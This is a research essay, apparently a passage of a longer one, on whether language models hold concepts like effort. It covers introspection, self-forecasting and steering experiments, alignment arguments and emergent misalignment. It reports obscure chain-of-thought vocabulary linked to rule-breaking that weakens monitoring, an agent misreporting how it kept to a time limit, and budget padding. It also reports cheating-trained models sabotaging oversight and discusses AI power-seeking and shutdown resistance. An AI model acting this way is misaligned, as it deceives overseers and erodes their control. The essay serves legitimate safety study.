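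| Task | Strain for a person | Tokens | Model's risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an overdue apology | high | few | low |
| Retell a favourite film scene by scene | low | many | low |
| Count the letters in a long word | low | few | high |
| Prove a difficult theorem | high | many | high |

Each quantity is high for a different pair of tasks. A representation that is high for the apology and the proof follows human strain, one that is high for the film and the proof follows the number of tokens, and one that is high for the letter puzzle and the proof follows the risk of failure. If the model counts letters reliably, another short task that it often fails could replace the puzzle. Researchers can already run a real experiment, which would need many tasks of each kind, ratings of strain from people, and repeated runs to measure the model's response length and success rate.

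Next, they would look for a representation that follows one of these quantities across domains. Probes can handle the three named quantities, as they already do for difficulty, provided that researchers train them on, say, maths and programming and test them on letters and legal work. To find an unnamed quantity, researchers could let the model choose between many pairs of tasks and adapt the AlphaZero method:

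$$v\cdot h_{\text{chosen}}\ge v\cdot h_{\text{rejected}}+\text{margin}$$

Researchers would have to present each pair in both orders, in case the model just prefers the first option. If $v$ predicted choices in new domains but didn't correlate with strain, tokens or risk, it would be a candidate for a concept without a name. The mathematics applies easily to language models, but Schut and colleagues tried the method only on AlphaZero. Their novelty filter would be less useful for a language model, which learns mostly from human text. Sparse autoencoders could supply more candidates, but the doubts described above about their features would still apply.

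Researchers could then use existing tools to test whether the candidate representation relates to a limited resource by changing the token budget stated in the prompt. A 5,000-token task uses 2.5% of a 200,000-token budget but exceeds a 2,000-token one. If the representation tracks how much of the budget a task uses, it should change when the prompt states the smaller budget, and the model should choose long tasks less often. A representation of how tiring people find the task should stay the same. Any number in the prompt will affect the activations, so researchers should also try prompts where the same number means something irrelevant, such as the population of a village.

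The next step is steering, which researchers have already used to change how long a model reasons. They could also apply it while the model chooses between tasks. Increasing the candidate should make the model avoid tasks that it would otherwise have picked, and random directions of the same size shouldn't have that effect. Researchers should also check that the steered model still describes both tasks correctly. If it describes the film as shorter than the apology, steering has changed its representation of the tasks rather than how it weighs them.

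The last requirement is that the model uses the concept in its own work but not when predicting what a person would do. Researchers could ask it to choose a task for itself and then ask which one Ann, who hates paperwork, would put off. Steering along the candidate direction should change the first answer but not the second. Steering along a direction for human strain should change only the second, which would show that the steering was strong enough to affect predictions about Ann. This is probably the hardest step to get right with current models, because they learned to write about work from people like Ann and may choose tasks for themselves partly by imitating them. If steering along the candidate direction changed both answers, it would be hard to tell whether the model had one shared concept of effort or was imitating a person in both cases.

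If a candidate passed, researchers could try to name it. They would train a new word on pairs of tasks, one high and one low on the candidate, and ask the model what the word means. Then they would try both the word and the model's description in the request "Choose the task that is least ___". If both led to the same choices across many kinds of task, the description would be a usable translation. If the word kept working but every description failed, the concept might have no short human equivalent, or the model might just be bad at describing it.

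## Do a model's own words show the concepts it uses?

A model may use a concept it can't describe. It can also talk fluently about a concept that plays no part in its work, and this case is easier to miss. For example, a model asked to move an old program to a new database might reply that the job is tedious and will take about two weeks. A person who thinks in terms of effort would say the same, but the model may not use that concept when it does the work.

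A model that calls a coding job "tedious" may be repeating what programmers write about such jobs, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when adding two numbers. Or the word may depend on something inside the model, such as a representation of how many steps the job will take, in which case changing that representation should change the word the model chooses. The model may also be using an ordinary word in its own sense, writing "tedious" about any job with many similar files, whether or not a person would mind doing it. Hewitt and colleagues found a mild case of this when the word "lack" made two models give short answers.

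### How long will it take?

"Two weeks" is easier to check than "tedious", because researchers can time the model. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then ran the tasks, which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times the real time, and the older GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. Both models' estimates rose somewhat with the real times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35, respectively). The other two, both small open models, tended to guess too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real times.

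Garikaparthi suspected that models judge duration by how hard a task sounds. He tested this with 11 pairs in which the harder-sounding task finished first, and GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two of them. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, but with four models in the test, the chance of at least one doing that badly by guessing is about 12%. The other three models got roughly half the pairs right. The differences in duration were also small, with 9.4 seconds against 10.1 in one pair. So this is weak evidence about how the models make their estimates.

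Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, ran a larger test on newer models with 222 tasks, from science questions to multi-hour programming jobs. They tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as agents, which can run commands and use tools. Each agent forecast how many minutes a task would take it, and then did the task in a separate run with no time limit. They measured the error as a factor:

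$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real time}},\ \frac{\text{real time}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

A forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute task is off by a factor of 3, and so is a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute task.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median real time | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
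| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

The forecasts rose almost in proportion to the real times, so they contain information about how long each task will take the agent and are not a stock answer, despite the identical medians. They also don't look like copies of human forecasts, since people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. In a preliminary test, the earlier Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. These models at least distinguish their own time from a person's, though they may do it with a rule of thumb, such as dividing the human figure by four.

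Predicting token use is a fairer test than predicting time, because a model's activations contain no information about how fast the chips are running. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models to predict how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 real software problems. The models could look through the code and run commands before answering. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to predict too few tokens, as Lin and colleagues also found with other tasks.

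Human judgements of difficulty weren't a good guide either. Experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the tokens used. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Part of the models' error is unavoidable, because even with perfect information about itself, a model couldn't predict at the start which files it would read repeatedly. When the same model worked on the same problem four times, its highest token count was on average about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as high. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) addresses this variation with a separate predictor that revises its forecast during the run.

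The models in these tests mostly overestimated their time and underestimated their tokens. The studies used different models and tasks, but this is roughly what you'd expect from a model that has some idea of a job's size but has never learned to convert it into minutes or tokens.

Models estimate how long a finished run took more accurately than they forecast it, as long as they have timing information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents how long 23 finished runs had taken. Sol's typical error was only 1.07 when it could see the record of its run, which included timestamps and command durations. Many agents searched these records for clock readings. Without such cues, and without the model's hidden reasoning, Sol's typical error rose to 5.4 and the others' to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Astra initially gave no number in 29 of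 its 46 answers, which seems the right response, while Sol always gave one.

A model can also make a sensible remark about time while behaving in a way that doesn't match it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to work on one question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it looked at the clock, then wrote that it was checking the time to keep to the requested limit. It answered after 15 minutes.

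### Planting a thought

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a model is describing its own state. A model can correctly say that it is a transformer because its training taught it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore also requires that the description would change if the state changed, and that the state affects the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that notices an obsession with bread by reading its own earlier text fails this last requirement.

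Lindsey's last requirement is that the model represents the fact that it is in the state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because it was pushed towards that word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

He tested Anthropic's Claude models with 50 words. For each word, he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average for other words:

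$$v_{\text{word}}=h_{\text{word}}-\text{mean}(h_{\text{other words}})$$

He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added a multiple of $v_{\text{word}}$ to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The same injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. Some failures were odd, such as when the model responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

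Lindsey also injected directions with no known meaning. The model detected random directions in only 9 of 100 trials, and only at much higher strengths than word vectors required. It detected reversed word vectors, $-v_{\text{word}}$, about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. In both cases it named concepts such as "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that these answers were confabulated. If he is right, a model can detect a state that it has no word for and still name an arbitrary human concept, so a confident name is poor evidence of what the state represents.

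*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation based on open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model has features that push it to answer "No" by default. Many kinds of injected direction activate other features that suppress these, and the model then reports a thought. Naming the thought depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lindsey's results, because the first mechanism could work even when there is nothing sensible to name.

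Detection depends heavily on training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. After that training, at a moderate injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections and raised no false alarms. The researchers suspected that training had also taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction involved in refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms, and the model both detected and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. So when a model denies that a task involves anything like effort, the denial may reflect its training more than its concepts.

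These experiments test whether a model notices something out of place. A concept that normally governs its work wouldn't be out of place, so the model might not report it even if it could detect every injection. A better test for effort would use the direction that Sheng and colleagues found, which makes a model reason for longer. Researchers could steer the model along this direction while asking it how long its next answer will be. If its estimate rose with the real length, but its estimate of the length of another model's answer didn't, that would be good evidence that its words depend on the state that controls its work.

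### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues examined which internal representations a model can report, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how much a small change to an activation $h$ would change the model's last-layer activations, at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

$$J=\text{average of}\ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h}$$

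Multiplying an activation by $J$ and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts identifies words the model is ready to produce in general, rather than those it is about to produce in one particular text. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of such rates of change.

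The lens often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, these words included "halfway" and "done". This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can represent its progress through a task in a form that it could report.

The lens gives each token its own direction, so the researchers could split a concept's representation into a part made from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounts for 6–7% of the variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and they replaced its choice with another sport just before it answered. Replacing only the first part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced only the remainder with a change scaled to the same size.

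The same small part matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model represents "spider" before answering 8. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

Many computations don't go through these representations, including some counting that people would have to do deliberately. An earlier study by Gurnee found that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a count of characters to decide where to break a line. In the new experiments, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text and broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared and the model answered 46, and the same replacement changed its answer to 65. The results were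 similar across 11 passages.

A model could track its remaining tokens in the same way. The count could then determine when the model stops reasoning without appearing in its chain of thought. If someone asked whether it was running out of tokens, the model might answer correctly using a separate copy of the count that it can report. Changing that copy would change the answer but not when the model stops.

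A word can also appear in the lens during a task without affecting how the model does that task. "Spanish" appeared both when the model continued a Spanish text and when it named the text's language. Replacing it with "French" changed which language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. So finding "tedious" in the lens would not show that tedium affects how the model works.

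The other 93% may hold more information about each named concept, in a form the model uses for something other than speech. It isn't evidence of concepts that people lack, because the figure comes from concepts with ordinary names. The lens can't count unnamed concepts, since it only has directions for single tokens in the vocabulary. The result does suggest that asking a model is a poor way to find unnamed concepts. If reports depend almost entirely on the part tied to words, a concept with no such part would hardly affect them.

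### Words with a private use

The words in a chain of thought differ from answers to questions about the model because the model writes them while it works, and each one affects what comes next. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, described strange vocabulary in the chains of thought of models such as OpenAI's o3. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in general web text.

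Some of the words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant the people overseeing the model, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to go with breaking rules. "Illusions" and "overshadow" kept changing meaning and turned up in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". The researchers suggest that the model uses these words as a kind of shorthand.

"Watchers" is a new label for something people already have a word for, so it is weak evidence of an alien concept. "Illusions" is a better candidate, but its use keeps shifting, so it may have no definite meaning. Researchers could test a translation by replacing the word halfway through a chain of thought and letting the model continue. If "overseers" leads to the same decisions as "watchers", it is a good translation. If deleting "illusions" changes the decisions and no replacement preserves them, the word has a function that nobody has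 managed to translate.

Vocabulary like this matters for safety because developers read chains of thought to check what a model intends. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Some models write whole passages that people can't follow, not just odd words. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The Claude models were easier to read. DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, and this suggests that reinforcement learning caused the illegibility.

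The evidence on whether these illegible passages help is mixed. The study's author found that accuracy dropped heavily when models had only the legible parts of their reasoning. But among many attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more or less likely to be right. The second comparison seems more informative, because cutting passages out leaves gaps that could hurt accuracy even if the passages meant nothing. The author thinks some of the illegible text is probably meaningful but may not work much better than legible reasoning. Alternatively, training may have rewarded useless text because it happened to appear alongside correct answers.

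Some of the strangeness may not come from the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ran the same code on R1 through a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. A commenter also had trouble reproducing the R1 result. If the text depends this much on who runs the model, not every strange phrase should be treated as evidence of R1's concepts.

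Small models can learn to write nonsense words that don't disrupt their reasoning. In *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems and made its choice of tokens unusually random. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" spread through its working, and the same words appeared in separate training runs. Its accuracy held steady or improved, and the steps that led to the answer remained readable between the stray words. In a related experiment, when asked, a model couldn't explain strange tokens it had just written.

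They also trained a larger, 7-billion-parameter model to match a token budget. After long training with a budget of 50 tokens, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and focused on writing exactly 50 tokens. With a budget of 500, it sometimes finished the problem and made up a second one to fill the space. Someone judging the model's effort from its words would mistake this padding for extra work.

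## Can we predict what an AI will want by reasoning in human terms?

People often predict what someone will do by asking how much trouble it would be. Most people would benefit from more money and influence, but few spend decades pursuing great power, because it would take too much work. By the same reasoning, perhaps an AI wouldn't bother either, which would be reassuring.

*Laziness in AI*, a short forum post, starts from the same observation but draws a different conclusion. It argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power, because computing power, money and contacts help with nearly everything. Ordinary people mostly don't act this way, which the post attributes to laziness rather than a lack of intelligence. It says people like comfort, fear hard work and tend to do what everyone else does. The post therefore suggests making AIs lazy on purpose, which would be unnecessary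 if they would be lazy anyway.

The reassuring argument depends on one term in a calculation. Suppose that an agent seeks power when

$$\text{chance of success}\times\text{gain}>\text{effort}+\text{other costs}$$

and that power is worth 1,000 points, the chance of getting it is 1%, and the other costs, such as the risk of punishment, come to 5 points. The left side is 10. For a person who would find the work as bad as losing 50 points, the right side is 55, so it isn't worth trying. For an AI with the same prospects and no cost of effort, the right side is only 5. (The numbers are invented.)

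The premise about people is also doubtful. Many people have almost no chance of gaining great power, and others are content with what they have or would dislike what they'd have to do to get it. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists four things that determine whether an AI goes "rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or taking over: how satisfied it is with its best acceptable option, how averse it is to the means, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power. Effort isn't on the list, and any of the four could hold an AI back. So an AI that isn't deterred by effort won't necessarily seek power, but if it doesn't, there must be some other reason.

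Effort would hold an AI back only if the AI treated work as a reason against an action. It would also have to count work done by its copies and by any programs it sets running, or it could delegate. And gaining power would have to take more work than it saves. This last condition may be the hardest to meet. People who hate housework hire cleaners, and an AI that wanted to do as little computation as possible over the next ten years might similarly start by getting control of someone else's computers.

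### Building in laziness

The author of *Laziness in AI* proposes that half of an AI's score should depend on not working too hard in the next hour. After one easy hour the AI would have secured 50% of the score for good, after two hours 75%, and after three 87.5%. If the total is fixed, the penalty soon fades. After ten easy hours, the AI has secured all but

$$2^{-10}\approx0.1\%$$

of the score, so working flat out from then on costs it almost nothing. The designers would have to restart the schedule every hour to keep the penalty strong.

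One commenter suggested penalising an AI for the physical energy its plan requires. An AI that wants to see smiles could speak kindly to everyone or wire up everyone's facial muscles, and kind words take less energy. The same commenter also suggested penalising the computation it takes to find a plan, which would favour simple plans that people can understand, though a simple plan can still be terrible. The two penalties can conflict, since a plan to take over a power station might take little computation to find but an enormous amount of energy to carry out.

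Another commenter compared the proposal to quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from a set of fairly good actions rather than always taking the best one. This makes a dangerous action unlikely on any given occasion, but small chances add up. The commenter imagines a bomb that takes ten steps to build, with a 0.1% chance that any given action is the next step. If finished steps stay finished, the AI needs on average

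$$\frac{10}{0.001}=10{,}000$$

actions to complete the bomb. At one action a second, that's less than three hours. The commenter also pointed out that a lazy AI couldn't do anything very clever, and that designers would still have to make sure training gave it the intended goal.

### Knowing a cost and wanting to reduce it

An AI could know exactly how much work a plan takes and not mind at all. Someone staying in a hotel may know how much hot water a long shower uses but take one anyway, because the hotel pays. If an AI chooses between plans by

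$$\text{score}=\text{benefit}-\lambda\times\text{predicted work}$$

then it needs a good estimate of the work, and it also needs a value of λ above zero. The two are independent. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents' forecasts of their own working time rise with the real times, which is evidence about the estimate but not about λ.

Penalizing token use during training doesn't guarantee a positive λ, because it may only teach the AI a habit of being brief. Even if the AI does want to save tokens, a large enough benefit will outweigh any given amount of work if λ is fixed. An AI that avoids small talk to save tokens might therefore still use billions of them on a plan it considers important.

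Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar distinction about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who expect any superintelligence to enjoy discovery, since a mind that never investigated anything would miss useful facts. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a capable AI has to investigate. But they think this argument wrongly assumes that a mind must either enjoy discovery or never look into anything. It could also estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be:

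$$\text{value of information}=\sum_i P(\text{answer}_i)\,\max_a V(a\mid\text{answer}_i)-\max_a V(a)$$

Here $V(a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now, and $V(a\mid\text{answer}_i)$ is its value once the answer is known. Suppose an odd patch of ground has a 1% chance of hiding treasure worth 1,000 coins, and digging costs 20 coins. Digging blindly loses 10 coins on average, so without more information the best action is to walk away. If a metal detector could show whether the treasure was there, you would dig only when it was, gaining 0.01 × 980 = 9.8 coins on average. Using the detector is therefore worth up to 9.8 coins, whether or not treasure excites you.

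Someone might object that curiosity is useful precisely when nobody can estimate its benefit in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from past cases that investigating strange things is sometimes useful, and adopt a policy of doing so. It might always investigate a squawking noise in the bathroom, but look into discoloured soil only when that takes few resources.

The difference between the feeling and the calculation matters when they lead to different behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then eats the best one over and over until the end of time. Someone who expected it to get bored would correctly predict the million years of variety but wrongly expect the variety to continue.

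Effort fits the same pattern. The useful part of the concept is dividing a limited resource between tasks, which an AI with a token limit has a reason to do. We can therefore predict that it will avoid wasting tokens when they are scarce, but not that it will settle for a modest life, because that comes from how people happen to weigh work against comfort.

Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about very capable minds, which they expect to find efficient methods. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. A model that learned from human writing might also act curious or lazy simply because people do.

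### Correction and human values

The concept that a goal is about can differ between humans and AIs, just as the feeling behind the goal can. Yudkowsky thinks this is especially likely for corrigibility and human values, because he considers both heavily reflective. Suppose developers train an AI to accept correction, and it learns a concept that covers every correction it has seen. Whether the concept covers other cases may still depend on how the AI works. The AI might count a change to its instructions as a correction but a change to its parameters as an attack.

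In one description of corrigibility, Yudkowsky asks how an AI that builds another AI, and knows it may make mistakes in doing so, would want the second AI to behave. He hopes the answer has a simple core that would be the same for any builder, including aliens. Wentworth noticed that this description is extremely reflective, but the behaviour it picks out may not be. Similarly, the description "whatever Ann would cook if she were tired" depends on Ann's mind, but if the answer is lentil soup, you can recognize it without knowing anything about her.

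Wentworth suggested that corrigibility overlaps a lot with the way people pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that serve a larger plan, and that the two may be the same thing. For example, someone who buys flour for a friend's party won't spend the whole party budget on it, and will stop if the friend cancels the party. An AI that treated every task this way would leave room for other people's plans and accept changes to its own. If Wentworth is right, an AI would have good reason to know the concept, because any planner has to handle instrumental goals. But it still wouldn't have to treat its own main goal as part of somebody else's plan.

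A commenter on the same thread asked why human values should count as reflective at all, when a biologist can describe what a species of animal values. Another replied that people care about their own emotional states and want some control over their own futures. A robot that minimizes the amount of blue in the world has a much less reflective goal. An AI could still learn that people want control over their futures by observing them, as a biologist observes animals. But if it had a similar value itself, it would want control over *its own* future, which would be a concern.

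Lucius Bushnaq expects an AI that predicts people to represent their values fairly explicitly, and perhaps also how those values would change if people thought more about them. But he sees little reason for the AI's own values to resemble them. He hopes the representation would still be useful, because if researchers could read human values from an AI's internals and could also give an AI a chosen goal, they could make those values the goal. A commenter objected that the values people profess don't match what they do, and that neither their professed values nor their behavior would give clear answers in situations far from ordinary life. If so, the AI could represent human values accurately and still lack the guidance people want from it.

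Wentworth expects an AI to use human concepts differently from people, even if it needs those concepts to predict people. He concludes that people can't rely on their intuitions about how an AI will use them. This doesn't worry him much, because the first things he wants from a strong AI are closer to hard science and engineering than to reasoning about people. That reassurance applies to designing a battery, but not to a request to stop when a job no longer seems worthwhile, which depends on a human concept.

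### Why translation may not be enough

Several people in the thread wondered why it matters that an AI's concepts differ from ours if it can translate between them. It could learn what people mean by "company" by predicting whether they'd call something a company. One commenter suggested asking it to optimize a company in a way that people would accept after a lot of deliberation, with every word taken in its human sense.

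Wentworth answered with the example of his quantum-field AI, which can talk to people without thinking about companies. He added that exam courses already teach students to guess which answer the grader will mark as correct. A very strong AI might get top marks by simulating the grader as a physical system, without considering what the questions mean.

In the exam case, if the answer key has a mistake, an AI that predicts the grader will give the wrong answer and get full marks. It has translated perfectly into what the grader believes, but someone who wanted the truth would need a different translation, from the AI's knowledge of the subject into human words.

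The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, focused on this problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to reveal what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. Developers train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the right answer. A reporter could pass this training by translating the AI's knowledge into human terms, or by predicting what a person would say after watching the cameras. The two methods give the same answers in every training case and differ only when a thief fools the cameras.

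Training the first kind of reporter is harder if the AI's ontology doesn't match ours. People might think of the vault in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks only in terms of atoms, or of something more basic that physicists haven't discovered. Then no variable in the AI means "the diamond is in the vault", so the reporter has to work that out from the AI's other variables. Predicting what a person would say may be easier, since people's beliefs about the vault are much simpler than the vault itself.

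The commenters are right that a capable AI could translate between its own concepts and human ones. But an AI that can answer "Would people call this a company?" might not use the answer when it acts. If it does, its goal may depend on what people would say, which it could change by deceiving them.

Another commenter doubted that a correct translation always exists. A thermostat seems to want a certain temperature, but nothing in it determines whether it wants that temperature at its sensor, in the room or everywhere in the world. The commenter thinks that people will look much the same to a superintelligence. This seems too pessimistic about everyday words, since people, unlike thermostats, can answer follow-up questions. The argument is more convincing for situations that people have never thought about.

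In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines people who serve ants. In one story, people enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms and release them beside the ants' nests. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, people are allowed to do only things that an ant would recognize. When a fungus spreads, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't develop a treatment, and many colonies collapse. In a third, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and ends up sending some ants on trips at nearly the speed of light.

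Conitzer assumes that the technical problems of alignment are solved, so these failures come only from the ants' limited concepts. The comparison fits only if an AI is as far above people as people are above ants, and he suspects that many researchers have a less extreme AI in mind. People can also learn in ways that ants can't, as the grandmasters did when they learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. Conitzer doubts that people will always be able to do this, and mentions that they still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of work.

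### AI assistants as characters

Human terms work much better for today's language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict human writing, because it can't continue a story well without modelling what the people in it want. Later training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. The underlying network may be nothing like a person, but the Assistant has something like beliefs and preferences, so human psychology can help predict what it will do.

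This gives a method for predicting the effects of training. For each example, ask what sort of character would give that reply. A strict version of the idea treats training as an update of probabilities:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{reply})\propto P(\text{character})\times P(\text{reply}\mid\text{character})$$

Say that the model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of programs, and gives a 2% chance to a malicious one, who does so in half of them. After one program with a hole, the two are about equally likely. After two, the malicious character has a probability of about 98%. (These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version is too strong.)

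In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on only 6,000 programming requests with replies that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model with 44 prompts and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical actions. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice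 didn't become misaligned.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 whose activity had increased during fine-tuning and steered the model with each. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it made misaligned models behave better. Further training on 200 examples of good code was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

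Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards for bad advice. Each reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. The model still became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes mentioned characters such as a "bad boy". They suggest that general misalignment is easy to learn because the model already represents it. Rewards for cheating on real programming tasks had a narrower effect. That model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

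In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the change depends on something already in the model. He identified a small set of directions in the model's activations before any fine-tuning, then removed them throughout training on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But he used only one model, with 14 billion parameters, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data. This makes the drop to zero weaker evidence, because a model that learns nothing from bad data wouldn't become misaligned either.

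The category in these experiments is easy for people to recognize. The model behaves as if it had learned "I am a bad character" rather than "security holes go in Python code". Human terms described this result well once researchers had seen it, but it surprised them. A programmer who sees insecure code usually thinks of carelessness before malice.

A better test of human terms is whether they help us change how a model behaves. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful character would write it too, so writing it is no longer a sign of malice. The persona account therefore predicts that adding such requests to the same training examples will prevent broad misalignment, and it does. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play, but learns to bully if adults praise real bullying.

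### Where the human picture breaks down

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment involves more than a change of character. When models trained on insecure code had to play many different people, their activations varied in fewer ways than those of the original models or of models trained on secure code. If training has damaged a model's ability to keep characters apart, asking what a villain would do may not predict its behaviour well.

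Some model errors are also hard to connect with any character. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 is 8, answered that the sum was wrong, and then apologized and said it was right. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to play a consistent Assistant but failed. That's plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any behaviour fits if human-like behaviour is attributed to the character and strange behaviour to failures to play it consistently.

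Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect more than what the Assistant says. A user writes that a coin toss will decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it dislikes, and the model continues the user's message. In one case, it gave the outcome leading to the preferred task an 88% chance and the other outcome 1%. Before Assistant training, the model gave each outcome about 50% on average. We can't tell from this experiment whether the Assistant's character carries over into other text or the network has preferences of its own.

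A system can also behave in ways that none of the characters it plays intends. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could play Alice, who knows what happened and lies. Or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, who knows nothing about events after 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still deceives the user, and we would miss this if we only asked whether the Assistant is honest.

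Marks and colleagues aren't sure how much of a model's behaviour the persona account explains. They expect the case for it to weaken if developers do much more training after the initial learning from text, or train models on things people don't do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data. They say the account didn't become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when such training grew a lot.

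The persona account also suggests another version of the argument about laziness. A model with no aversion to effort might still not seek power, because it is playing an ordinary, unambitious person. But developers train agents to keep working on long tasks, which may favor persistent characters, and the most persistent characters in books aren't always people you'd want to have power.

### Numbers that carry a preference

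Subliminal learning is harder to predict by reasoning in human terms. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on them, starting from a copy of the same model without the owl instruction. The student's chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from roughly 12% to 60%. Numbers written by a misaligned teacher made students misaligned, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

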